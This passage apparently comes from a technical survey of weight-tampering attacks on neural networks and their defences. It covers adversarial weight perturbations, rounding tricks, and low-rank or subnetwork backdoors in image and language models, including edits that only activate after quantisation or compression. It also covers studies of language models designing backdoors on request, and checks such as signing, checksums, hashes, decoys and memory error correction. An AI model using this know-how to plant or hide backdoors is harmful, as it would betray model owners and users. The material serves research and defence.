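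| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 80% | 45% | 80% | 45% |
| 2% | 80% | 39% | 78% | 38% |
| 6% | 79% | 36% | 76% | 22% |
| 10% | 78% | 34% | 77% | 8% |

At 2% the attack did barely better than random changes. At 10% it removed more than four-fifths of the network's robustness, while random changes removed about a quarter. Ordinary accuracy at 10% differed by no more than a point between the attack and the random changes.

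An owner who knew VGG19's exact original accuracy might notice that it had dropped by three points. Checking for a drop would not reveal the attack on ResNet56, whose accuracy rose from 83% to 87% while its adversarial accuracy fell from 49% to 1%. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, so the attack probably reversed that loss. To detect the attack, the owner would have to repeat the robustness test, which takes far more computation because it searches for an adversarial perturbation of every image.

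The attack matters only to owners who have made their models robust to adversarial inputs, because an ordinary classifier has almost no adversarial accuracy to lose at this input limit (8/255 per pixel).

Attacks with narrower goals need smaller weight changes. Yu and colleagues also chose 100 images that VGG19 had classified robustly and altered the weights separately for each one. A 2% limit was enough to make the network easy to fool on every image, and it still labelled all 100 unaltered images correctly. They also tried to lower accuracy on a single class. With a 10% limit, accuracy on that class fell to 1%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 80%. Overall accuracy would then be about 72%, and testing each class separately would expose the attack.

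A variant swaps pairs of weights within a layer instead of shifting them. The layer keeps the same set of values, so a check on the distribution of weights would not detect the attack. This variant was weaker, however. Swaps in 16 of VGG19's weight tables cut adversarial accuracy to 22% and ordinary accuracy to 74%.

#### What the theorems prove

The simplest existence proof by Yu and colleagues covers a network with one hidden layer and a single input x₀, and its construction shows why the attack is possible.

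Suppose a hidden unit has weights (0.5, 0.5) and receives the input (1, 1), so it computes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If an attacker changes the weights to (0.55, 0.45), the unit still computes 1, because the change (0.05, −0.05) is perpendicular to the input. But if the input is then altered to (1.1, 0.9), the unit computes 1.01, whereas the original weights would still give 1. The weight change has made the unit sensitive to input changes in a direction it previously ignored.

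The effect is tiny with two inputs and grows with their number. If each weight may change by γ and each input by ε, a unit with n inputs shifts by at least ε × γ × (n − 1). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so with ε = 8/255 and γ = 0.001 the shift is about 0.1 per unit. The attacker chooses the signs so that every unit pushes the output towards the same wrong label. The push is certain to succeed if the number of hidden units is greater than

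2A / (min(εγ(n − 1), b) × c × η)

Here A bounds the gap between any two labels' scores near x₀, c is the smallest difference between the output weights of two labels, and η is the fraction of hidden units whose output on x₀ exceeds b. The theorem assumes these constants exist and that c and η are positive.

Extending the result from one input to all inputs requires a stronger assumption, that the weight change is perpendicular to every normal image. This is possible only if there are directions in which normal images never vary. Handwritten digits on a black background satisfy this, because changing a weight attached to a pixel that is always black does not affect any normal image. Under this assumption, Yu and colleagues prove that accuracy does not fall and that at least half of all inputs gain an altered version that fools the network. They say that CIFAR-10 clearly meets the condition,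 but this is doubtful because its 60,000 colour photographs probably vary at least a little in all 3,072 dimensions. The condition would then hold only approximately, and accuracy would stay nearly the same.

The theorem about deep networks mentioned earlier requires a number of layers that grows with 1/γ², so halving γ, the limit on each weight, roughly quadruples the required depth. The proof also assumes that several constants stay above a fixed minimum in every layer, which nobody has shown for trained networks.

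The experiments support the claim about depth. Adding 32 layers to VGG19 cut its adversarial accuracy after a 4% attack from 30% to 19%, though the deeper network also lost more ordinary accuracy. Making VGG19 up to 2.5 times wider made little difference, even though the one-hidden-layer theorem relies on width. A later version by Yu and colleagues, published in 2023, also proves existence for L0 limits and reports large losses of robustness in networks trained by several robust methods.

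### Two attacks with the same name

Duan and colleagues test ParDef against a continuous attack they call the Adversarial Parameter Attack (APA). It repeatedly shifts the weights to raise the ordinary loss, with an L∞ limit between 1/255 and 16/255, and rounds the result to the 8-bit grid after each step. Yu and colleagues use the same name for a different attack. Duan and colleagues do not cite them, and cite the 2019 bit-flip paper as the source of APA.

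The APA of Duan and colleagues is meant to make the network misclassify ordinary images, and its success rate counts only those errors. The attack that cut VGG19's adversarial accuracy to 8% lowered its ordinary accuracy only from 80% to 77%, so its success rate by this measure could be as low as 4%. A defence could therefore work well against the APA and give no protection against a loss of robustness that barely changes ordinary accuracy.

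Their version also looks weak as a test of ordinary accuracy. At a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, it fooled an unprotected ResNet32 on only 20% of the CIFAR-10 images the network had classified correctly. Sun and colleagues reduced a ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance with shifts of 0.01 and a single gradient computation. The networks differ and the two limits may be in different units, but rounding could also contribute to the gap. If an update moves a weight by less than half a grid step, rounding undoes it and the attack makes no progress.

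### Why the size of a change can mislead

An L2 or L∞ limit applies to the stored numbers, but many different sets of numbers produce exactly the same network. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows this using the fact that ReLU(αz) = α × ReLU(z) for any positive number α. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by α and dividing the next layer's weights by α therefore leaves every output the same.

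Suppose a chain has two weights, 0.5 and 0.4, with a ReLU between them. An input of 2 gives ReLU(1) × 0.4 = 0.4. Multiplying the first weight by α = 10 and dividing the second by α changes them to 5 and 0.04, but the output is still ReLU(10) × 0.04 = 0.4. An attacker now raises both weights by 0.02.

| Weights | Output before | Output after raising both by 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.437 |
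| 5 and 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.602 |

The same attack budget does more than five times as much damage to the second version, although the two networks compute the same function. The damage differs because rescaling changes the sum of absolute gradients. Multiplying one layer's weights by α divides its gradients by α, and dividing the other layer's weights by α multiplies its gradients by α. Dinh and colleagues prove that a suitable α can make the curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large. Their paper is about whether flat loss surfaces explain why networks work well on new data, but the result also applies to attacks.

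A fixed L∞ limit makes comparisons between networks less reliable. If shifting weights by 0.001 ruins an image classifier but barely affects a translation model, part of the difference may come from the typical size of their weights. A defender could also make a network look more robust under such a limit by rescaling its layers, though an attacker who can rescale them too could undo the gain.

Limiting the change relative to the size of the weights helps. A limit set as a fraction of each layer's range cancels the effect of rescaling whole layers, but not of rescaling a single neuron by multiplying its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing ones. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling single neurons defeats earlier measures of flatness that were meant to be scale-free. The percentage limit that Yu and colleagues use in their experiments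 avoids both problems, because the permitted change to each weight is proportional to the weight itself. However, this means that a weight of zero can never change.

### What rounding to 8 bits removes

Rounding seems to be a natural defence against tiny weight shifts. How well it works depends on whether the attacker changes the weights before or after quantisation.

An attack that simply raises the loss should largely survive rounding, as long as each weight's position between two grid points is unrelated to its gradient. Suppose the attacker shifts the floating-point weights by 0.001 and the owner then rounds them with a scale of 0.01. A weight of 0.803 becomes 0.804, and both round to the integer 80, so the change disappears. A weight of 0.8045 becomes 0.8055, which rounds to 81 instead of 80. Because the shift is a tenth of a step, about one weight in ten crosses a rounding boundary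 and moves by a full step of 0.01, ten times the original shift. The first-order estimate of the damage therefore stays about the same on average. Rounding also adds an error of up to 0.005 to every weight, but these errors have no particular relation to the gradient and mostly cancel.

Yu and colleagues' 10% changes are larger than this. A 10% shift moves any weight stored as an integer of about 10 or more, out of a maximum of 127, by at least one full step, so rounding cannot erase it.

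Rounding may more easily disrupt changes that depend on a precise combination of weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes tests on language models with backdoors planted in their weights. After rounding to the 8-bit grid, Phi-2 scored 0.7, GPT-2 scored 0.5 and Phi-4-mini scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even Phi-2 no longer produced the attacker's exact text. At 4 bits, where each step is about 18 times coarser, every score was 0. Only three of the six models in the main comparison had produced the exact text before rounding, so some of the failures may not be due to rounding. The tests also did not establish whether the 4-bit models were still useful.

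An attacker who changes the integers after quantisation can't change a weight by less than one step, so an L∞ limit below one step rules out every change. But with a scale of 0.01, one step is ten times the shift that lowered ResNet-34's accuracy by 50 points, and the attacker does not have to move every weight.

Attackers can also exploit rounding. Alizadeh and colleagues treat ordinary rounding as an L∞ change of at most half a step, and an attacker who controls the quantisation software can choose which weights to round up and which to round down. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) reports that this choice alone was enough to plant a backdoor in VGG-16 that worked on every triggered image and reduced accuracy by 0.8%.

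An attacker can also do the opposite and hide an attack in the floating-point file. A full-precision weight can change within a certain range and still be rounded to the same integer. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses such ranges to build language models that behave normally at full precision and maliciously after quantisation. An owner who tests only the full-precision model can therefore miss malicious behaviour in the 8-bit copy that users receive.

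## Structured attacks on channels, layers and low-rank directions

A continuous attack picks a direction for each weight separately, while a structured attack changes weights together when they act on the same signal inside the network. Structured attacks are the least studied and least clearly defined kind of parameter attack. Researchers measure the size of a sparse attack by a count and that of a continuous attack by a norm, but they have no agreed measure for a structured attack. Work on coordinated weight edits has grown quickly in 2026, but most of it is about planting backdoors, not making a network fail outright.

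### Why related weights are worth attacking together

Every channel of a convolutional layer takes input from all the channels of the layer before it. If both layers have 64 channels, corrupting one channel in the first gives all 64 in the second a bad input, and the error reaches every layer after that without the attacker changing any weights beyond the first layer.

The same reasoning applies to directions. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, and an attacker adds uᵢ × vⱼ to the weight in row i and column j. The new output is

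W·x + u × (v · x)

where v · x multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products. An input with v · x = 0 gives exactly the old output. Every other input has its output pushed along u, by an amount proportional to v · x.

A last layer might compute a cat score with weights (0.8, 0.3) and a dog score with weights (0.4, 0.5). An attacker who adds uvᵀ to these weights, with u = (−0.3, 0.3) and v = (1, −1), changes them to (0.5, 0.6) for cat and (0.7, 0.2) for dog.

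| Input | v · x | Scores before | Scores after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0 | cat 1.1, dog 0.9 | cat 1.1, dog 0.9 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | cat 1.6, dog 0.8 | cat 1.0, dog 1.4 |

All four weights have moved by 0.3, yet the first input's scores are unchanged. An owner who tested only inputs like (1, 1) would see nothing wrong.

Changing one output channel of a convolutional layer is a rank-one change to its weights. If the weights are arranged as a matrix with one row per output channel, the change affects a single row, so it can be written as uvᵀ, where u has one nonzero entry.

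### The smallest change that flips an answer

The change in the example is larger than it needs to be. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* gives an exact formula for the smallest one. Let z be the list of numbers entering a layer and d the change that the attacker wants in the layer's output. For a single input, the smallest change by L2 norm adds

dᵢ × zⱼ / ‖z‖²

to the weight in row i and column j. This is a rank-one change, and its length is ‖d‖ / ‖z‖.

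To make the cat and dog scores equal for the input (2, 0), the attacker needs d = (−0.4, 0.4). The formula then gives a weight change of length 0.28, which lowers the first cat weight by 0.2 and raises the first dog weight by 0.2. The general bound given earlier, γ / (√2 · L), is also 0.28, because the margin γ is 0.8 and L, which for a last layer is the length of its input, is 2. The bound is therefore tight for a last layer.

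This smallest change also flips the label of the input (1, 1), which now scores 0.9 for cat and 1.1 for dog. An attacker who wants to preserve that answer has to add it as a constraint. The smallest change then has the same pattern as the table above, with 0.2 in place of 0.3, and its length is 0.4, about 40% longer than without the constraint. The paper also shows that changing the outputs for r inputs requires a change of rank at most r, so an attack on a few inputs can always be low-rank within a layer.

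The exact formula has two restrictions. It covers one layer at a time, although the paper proves that spreading a change over more layers never increases the minimum. It also requires the rest of the network to be locally invertible, meaning that the attacker can trace the desired change in the final scores back to a change at the chosen layer. ReLU is locally invertible only where its inputs are positive. Pooling, which merges each patch of numbers into one, is not locally invertible, so the formula then gives a change that works but may not be the smallest. The bound based on L has neither restriction and holds for any architecture.

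In a test on a small five-layer network, the researchers trained changes to one layer at a time until the label flipped. No successful change was shorter than the formula's minimum, and the closest came within 7% of it.

The bound was much looser in a test of a ResNet-18 with a backdoor activated by pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. For one image, the bound ruled out a change of label up to 10% pruning, but the label did not flip until 17%, when the weights had moved more than 20 times the guaranteed distance. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since pruning does not move the weights in the worst direction. The guarantee is also not strictly proven, because the researchers estimated L from the slope at the current weights, and a strict proof needs a limit on the slope all the way from those weights to the new ones.

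### Backdoors that compression switches on

Owners often shrink a model by low-rank compression, which is a structured change to the weights. Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one components, and compression keeps the k largest and discards the rest. In the attack studied in the same paper, the attacker trains the model so that the small components suppress a backdoor, which becomes active when the owner discards them.

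For an input z whose correct label leads by a margin m, compression lowers the margin by

s = Σ σᵢ (δ · uᵢ)(vᵢ · z), summed over the discarded pieces

where σᵢ is the size of piece i, uᵢ and vᵢ are its two lists, and δ has a 1 for the correct class, a −1 for the runner-up and zeros elsewhere. The label flips when s is larger than m. If a triggered image has a margin of 3 and the discarded pieces contribute 5 of it, compression leaves a margin of −2. An image with no component along any of the discarded directions keeps its margin.

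The researchers compressed only the last layer in the tests below. For CIFAR-10, that layer has ten rows, so its rank is at most ten.

| Model and test | Rank | Accuracy | Triggered inputs given the attacker's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 (full) | 85.9% | 10.1% |
| | 8 | 85.1% | 96.2% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 200 (full) | 58.3% | 0.7% |
| | 190 | 57.2% | 99.4% |
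| Phi-2, question answering | 2,560 (full) | 84.0% | 45.5% |
| | 1,500 | 77.5% | 86.0% |

In the image tests, the backdoor had almost no effect at full rank, before compression. Its success rates of 10.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.7% on Tiny ImageNet were close to the 10% and 0.5% of images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class. The backdoor in the language model Phi-2 was much less well hidden, since it already worked on almost half of the triggered questions before compression.

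An owner can use the bound to work out how much compression is safe only if they can measure the margin on triggered inputs, which requires knowing the trigger. Any search for backdoors should therefore include the compressed model, as with quantised copies.

### Low-rank edits to language models

An attacker can also write a backdoor directly into a trained model. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts an existing technique for correcting facts in language models. The technique treats part of each layer as a memory in which a vector called a key (representing "the CEO of Apple", for example) retrieves a value ("Tim Cook"). A rank-one change can replace the value for one key.

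A backdoor needs more than one key, because a trigger word produces a different key in every sentence. Li and colleagues used one key for each of 15 triggered examples and one for each of their 15 clean counterparts, which limits the change in each edited layer to a rank of about 30. They also estimated which keys the layer handles in ordinary text and kept the change small along those directions, for the same reason that the example above spared the input (1, 1).

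The edit took about two minutes and reached success rates of up to 100% on triggered inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT2-XL on the same number of examples reached 74% and lowered the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by about 25%. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that BadEdit was tested mainly on classification, fact editing and dialogue sentiment, so its reliability in longer, open-ended writing is unknown.

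Later attacks use even narrower structures. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes taking over dormant neurons, which ordinary text seldom activates, and assigning one to each token the attacker wants the model to produce. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) describes an inexpensive language model that designed backdoors for other models from a plain-text request. One edit to a single neuron changed 6,144 of 1.24 billion weights. Other edits changed whole weight tables densely but shifted a table's norm by as little as 0.29% to 0.54%, and standard benchmark scores barely changed. Neither counting the changed weights nor measuring the change in norm would flag both types of edit.

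### The channel attack used to test ParDef

Duan and colleagues test their defence against a structured attack meant to make a network fail. The attack ranks channels by the gradients of their weights, changes the weights of the top 1, 3, 5 or 7 channels, and rounds the results to the 8-bit grid. In the six-weight example, channel A has the gradients (0.2, −0.1, −0.4) and channel B has (0.3, −0.5, 0.1). The absolute values sum to 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B, so an attacker limited to one channel would choose B.

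With five channels changed, the unprotected ResNet32 and VGG16 networks misclassified 80% to 93% of the images they had previously got right. The largest channels in a standard ResNet32 have 576 weights each, so even seven of them make up less than 1% of the network. Transformers have no convolutional channels in their main layers, so the attack on two unprotected image transformers changed hidden dimensions instead, 7 of 192 in one model and 14 of 384 in the other. These models then misclassified 85% to 91% of the images they had previously got right.

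The budget counts channels but does not limit how far each weight moves, so a five-channel attack could be small or enormous by the L2 norm. There is also no way to convert between five channels, 50 flipped bits and a shift of 8/255 in every weight. The success rates therefore do not show which of the three kinds of attack is the most dangerous.

### What "P3A" refers to

Duan and colleagues call this attack the Parameter Adaptive Adversarial Attack (P3A), but the published method of that name attacks inputs. In *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks via Parameter Adaptive Adversarial Attack*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adjust a model's weights only to find a better way to alter an image.

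A standard input attack computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and moves the image along it. Jin and colleagues nudge the weights, compute a second gradient g′ with the nudged weights, and check whether moving the image along g′ would raise the original model's loss more than moving it along g. To first order, it would if g′ · g is larger than g · g. With g = (1, 2) and g′ = (1.1, 2.1), the two values are 5.3 and 5, so the attack would use g′. The attack uses the nudged weights only to choose the direction, and its output is an altered image.

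The attack's success rate is the share of altered images that a model mislabels. In one test, ten networks with unmodified weights mislabelled, on average, 72.9% of the images made using another classifier, Inception-v3.

The "P3A" results for ParDef therefore come from a channel attack that Duan and colleagues put together themselves, and they should not be compared with published P3A figures. The paper cites DeepHammer for P3A, but DeepHammer is a sparse attack from 2020 that flips chosen bits, so the citation does not explain the channel attack. The code that Duan and colleagues released is probably the fullest definition of the attack. Their channel attack is at least strong against unprotected networks, unlike their continuous attack.

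### Replacing a subnetwork to plant a backdoor

*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that replaces a path through the network, usually one channel wide, with a tiny network trained separately to recognise a trigger. The tiny network outputs roughly zero for ordinary images and a large number, such as 20, when the trigger is present. The attack cuts the tiny network's connections to the rest of the model and adds its output to the score for the attacker's chosen class. The trigger then raises that score above every other class's, while ordinary images barely change it.

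The attacker needs to know the model's architecture and have a small set of ordinary images, but does not need the model's weights or gradients. The same replacement therefore works on any model with that architecture, however its owner trained it. Qi and colleagues ran ten trials for each architecture and reported the medians.

| Network | Image set | Triggered images given the attacker's label | Loss of ordinary accuracy (points) |
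| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.24 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 0.64 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 9.37 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.9% | 1.28 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 100% | 5.68 |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 99.9% | 13.56 |

The backdoor worked almost every time, and the loss in accuracy depended mostly on the network's width. Losing one channel out of hundreds hardly affects VGG-16, but MobileNet-V2 has few channels to spare. An owner who knew the model's original accuracy would notice a drop of 9 to 14 points.

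Qi and colleagues say that the replacement takes up less than 0.05% of VGG-16's capacity, but the attack alters more weights than that because it also zeroes the connections around the new path. In a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels, the path uses one of 262,144 small grids of weights, and isolating it zeroes another 1,022, for a total of 0.4% of the layer. Another version swaps the weights while the program is loading them, which leaves the file on disk unchanged, so checking that file would not reveal the attack.

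Planting a backdoor by hand takes skill, but language models can now do some of the work. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five language models the weights of three small networks and asked them in writing to add a backdoor, with no task data and no way to run the networks or compute gradients. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three, and its backdoors worked on 100% of the triggered test inputs. It changed six weights in a digit classifier, with no measurable loss of accuracy, and 83,407 in a ResNet-18, whose accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.5%. The study evaluated only the edited networks that the language models returned, so it does not show how often a request would succeed.

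The number of altered weights did not predict the damage well. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash planted an equally reliable backdoor in the ResNet-18 by changing only 29,769 weights, about a third as many as GPT-6 Astra did, but the network's accuracy on ordinary images fell to 69.5%.

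## Detecting and repairing altered weights

An owner who has an exact record of the correct weights can find any change to them without knowing how the attacker chose it. The most complete check of this kind is a cryptographic signature on the model file.

### Signing the model file

Signing starts with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short number called a digest, commonly 256 bits long. Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. The publisher combines the digest with a private key to make the signature. Anyone can check the signature against the file using the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can make a signature that passes this check for a different file. Posting an unsigned digest beside the file is weaker, because an attacker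 who can replace the file can often replace the digest too.

The check works equally well against all three kinds of attack, because any change to the stored bytes makes a file fail, however small the attack budget. In the six-weight example, flipping one bit, moving every weight by 0.02 and enlarging channel B by half all change the stored bytes, so all three altered files fail.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest, so one signature covers a model split across many files. Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue. A signature protects users only if the program that loads the model checks the signature and stops if the check fails.

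A valid signature proves who signed the file but does not prove that the weights are safe. Someone who plants a backdoor before signing gets a valid signature, and so does someone who publishes a backdoored model under their own name. Quantising signed weights to 8 bits also produces new bytes that the publisher's signature does not cover, so whoever converts the model has to test the result and sign it again. The rounding attacks described earlier exploit this conversion.

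A signature on the weight file does not protect against changes made after loading. A program that checks the file on disk and then reads it again to load it is also vulnerable, because one version of Qi and colleagues' subnetwork attack swaps the weights between the check and the second read. Hashing the bytes after they are in memory removes most of this risk. A signature check can detect altered weights but cannot repair them, so the owner also needs a clean copy. With both, the owner can already deal with tampering with stored weights, the only kind that ParDef covers.

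### Checks while the model runs

Hashing the whole model before every answer would catch run-time tampering too, but the computer would have to read every weight an extra time. Published run-time defences use much shorter checks. They keep reference values where the attacker supposedly cannot write, such as memory on the processor chip, and compare them with values computed from the weights in use.

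#### Checksums over groups of weights

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) designed a checksum to counter the progressive bit search. They ran the search 100 times on each of two 8-bit image classifiers, with ten flips per run. The search chose the top bit of a weight every time in ResNet-20 and 91% of the time in ResNet-18, so the checksum concentrates on top bits.

RADAR divides each layer's weights into groups, adds up the integers in each group to get a sum M, and stores two bits per group:

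S_A = ⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Flipping a top bit changes M by 128, which always changes S_B. Two flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes S_A but not S_B. Two flips in opposite directions cancel, so neither S_A nor S_B changes. To make cancelling pairs hard to arrange, RADAR builds each group from weights that lie far apart in the layer and uses a secret key to decide which weights to subtract instead of add. The processor recomputes the two bits whenever it fetches weights from main memory, so it checks the copy it is about to use.

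The six example weights, stored as the integers 50, −30, 80, 10, −60 and 20, show which changes this checksum detects. The table leaves out the secret key.

| Version of the weights | Sum M | S_A, S_B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70 | 0, 0 |
| Sparse (top bit of the third weight flipped) | −58 | 1, 1 |
| Continuous (every weight moved by two steps) | 70 | 0, 0 |
| Structured (channel B multiplied by 1.5) | 55 | 0, 0 |

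Only the sparse change raises an alarm, but a continuous attack on a whole network would probably be noticed too. If every weight in a group of 512 moves by one step, the sum drifts by about 18 on average and crosses a multiple of 128 roughly one time in seven. ResNet-18 has about 22,000 such groups, so thousands would fail. RADAR's repair would then make things worse.

One repair sets every weight in a failed group to zero. It suits bit-search attacks, which mostly pick weights near zero and make them large, so zero is usually closer to the original value than the corrupted value is. Ten bit flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.2%, and zeroing the failed groups restored it to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights or 66.3% with groups of 128. After a continuous attack, this repair would zero about a seventh of the network and leave the rest altered.

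An attacker who knows about the checksum can avoid flipping top bits. Li and colleagues found that in ResNet-20, about 30 flips of the second-highest bit did as much damage as ten top-bit flips. Flipping the second-highest bit changes M by 64, which changes the stored bits only about half the time. Storing a third bit per group, ⌊M / 64⌋ mod 2, catches these flips and increases the storage by half.

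#### Hashes of whole layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, reduce each protected layer to an 8-bit hash. The hash uses a table T that contains the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. It takes in the weights one at a time, in a secret order, and updates a running value h:

new h = T[h XOR x]

where x is the next weight and XOR gives a 1 wherever the bits of two numbers differ.

Altering a single weight always changes the hash. When the hash reaches that weight, it selects a different entry of T. All entries of T are different, so h changes at that step and stays different through every later one. If the attacker alters two or more weights, a later change can cancel an earlier one, by chance once in 256 times. An attack that alters several weights in each of five hashed layers would escape detection about once in a trillion times. These odds do not depend on the size or pattern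 of the changes, so hashing every layer would catch continuous and structured attacks as reliably as bit flips.

To save time, HashTAG normally hashes only the layers that a sensitivity analysis ranks as most vulnerable. Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that it detected every run of the progressive bit search with no false alarms, sometimes with only one layer hashed. However, hashing a fixed set of layers may not be enough. In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet-20 three times with 20 flips, using different sample images each time, and no layer received a flip in all three attacks. An attacker who knows which layers are hashed can also target others. HashTAG does not repair weights, so the owner has to reload the model after an alarm.

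#### Planted decoys

NeuroPots, a defence proposed by Liu and colleagues, influences which weights the attacker's search selects. It enlarges the output of a few chosen neurons, called honey neurons. As in the earlier rescaling example, making a neuron's output ten times larger and the weights that multiply it ten times smaller leaves the network's answers unchanged. A weight's gradient equals the signal that enters through it multiplied by an error term from later layers, so the gradients of these smaller weights become ten times larger, and a search that ranks weights by gradient will tend to pick them.

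The defence stores checksums and clean copies of the decoy weights, which make up about 0.5% of ResNet-34, in protected memory. While the model runs, it checks only these weights and overwrites any that have changed. If every flip landed on a decoy, this restores the exact original model, which zeroing cannot do.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows where the decoys are can bypass the defence completely, and they do not attempt repair in that case. The defence is also weak against attacks that ignore gradients. Deep Neural Lesion, for example, picks the largest weights, and the rescaling above would make the decoys smaller and so less likely to be hit. A continuous attack would alter the decoys along with everything else and be detected, but the clean copies would restore only 0.5% of the weights.

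The costs are small in all three designs.

| Defence | Test network | Stored reference data | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RADAR | ResNet-18 | 5.6 KB | 1.8% |
| HashTAG | several image classifiers | under 1.3 KB | under 1% |
| NeuroPots | ResNet-34 | 99 KB | about 5% |

The times come from different hardware, and RADAR's come from a simulated processor, so they are only roughly comparable. The networks are also small by current standards. With the same group size, RADAR would need about 4 MB of protected storage for a language model with 8 billion weights.

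#### What checks on weights leave out

Checks that cover only the main weight tables miss changes to other values that affect the computation. Liu and Chen (2026) point out in *Rotated Robustness* that existing ways of guarding critical weight bits do not adequately protect quantisation scales. Hashing the scales and biases along with the weights would fix this with little overhead, since there are few of them compared with the weights.

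Attackers can also target the machine instructions in a compiled model, which is a standalone program that runs without a framework such as PyTorch. Flipping a bit in an instruction can change the calculation while every weight stays correct. In *BitShield*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that defences designed for models in frameworks could not protect compiled ones, and proposed the first defence made for them.

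### How memory corrects its own errors

The extra bits that an error-correcting code stores are check bits, and the pattern of failed checks identifies the flipped bit. A small textbook version stores four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and three check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. The hardware sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of ones:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
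- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The data 1011 is stored as the block, or codeword, 0110011. If position 6 flips, the block becomes 0110001. Check 1 still passes, but checks 2 and 4 now cover an odd number of ones and fail. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, so the hardware flips position 6 back. This works because a different combination of checks covers each position.

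Adding one more bit, set so that the total number of ones is even, lets the hardware distinguish single errors from double ones. A single flip makes the total odd. Two flips keep it even but make at least one of the three checks fail, so the hardware reports an error it cannot repair.

Three flips make the total odd again, so they look like a single error. If positions 4, 5 and 6 flip, the block becomes 0111101 and all three checks fail. Their numbers, 1, 2 and 4, add up to 7, so the hardware flips position 7, which was correct. The block is now 0111100, which passes every check. The data bits are 1100 instead of 1011, but the hardware logs a successful repair.

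### Why a valid code does not prove that data is genuine

The block 0111100 is also the proper codeword for the data 1100, and anyone can compute it because the rules are public and use no key. An attacker who can write to memory does not need to compute it, because the memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes, adds correct check bits to whatever it stores. Someone who has gained write access by corrupting page tables can therefore replace any weight without the memory reporting an error.

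A defender needs a secret to detect forgery. A message authentication code is a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. An attacker without the key can only guess the tag, and a guess at an n-bit tag succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. RADAR and HashTAG also use secrets, but their tags have only 2 and 8 bits respectively, so they rely on the attack altering many groups or layers and on the secrets staying hidden. ParDef stores weights in coded form, so a defender should also check whether an attacker can compute a valid code for false weights.

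### GPUThor

An attacker who can only flip bits may also get past error correction, as *GPUThor* showed in August 2026. Memory chips resist Rowhammer by refreshing the neighbours of rows that programs access unusually often, and attackers evade this by also accessing decoy rows. Earlier attacks on graphics cards mostly accessed the decoys as often as the rows that caused the flips. GPUThor concentrates on the rows that cause the flips, accessing them about 6.6 times as intensively as the first Rowhammer attack on graphics cards did.

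With error correction off, this attack produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards of the Ampere generation, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The best earlier attack had produced 758 on the A6000. Error correction would still have repaired almost all of the new flips. The tests produced about 190,000 flips, and there were only 389 cases of two or three falling within the same 16-byte block. Nvidia does not publish its code, but the researchers inferred that it protects each block of that size with eight check bits, one fewer than a textbook code needs to catch every double error.

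The researchers could switch error correction on only for the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards did not allow it. They attacked four memory banks on the A6000 for about a day each and caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct. They also caused one triple error, which the card miscorrected by flipping a fourth bit and then counted as a repair. They had found only 53 double errors on the same card with error correction off, so counts from such runs can underestimate the risk. The paper demonstrates the attack with error correction on only for the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says it worked on all four cards.

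An uncorrectable error on one of these cards stops every program running on it until someone resets the card. At about one error per hour and 18 minutes per reset, a cloud machine would be unavailable about 23% of the time. An attacker can also use the errors to take full control of the host computer. After an uncorrectable error, programs already running on the card can read the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the card stops them, and a miscorrected triple error does not stop them. The researchers used both effects to corrupt page tables and take over the host with error correction on. Finding suitable memory cells took about four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes.

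An attacker who controls the host can also defeat most run-time checks. Li and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker cannot corrupt the operating system's kernel. An attacker with full control could switch off their check.

#### Nvidia's response

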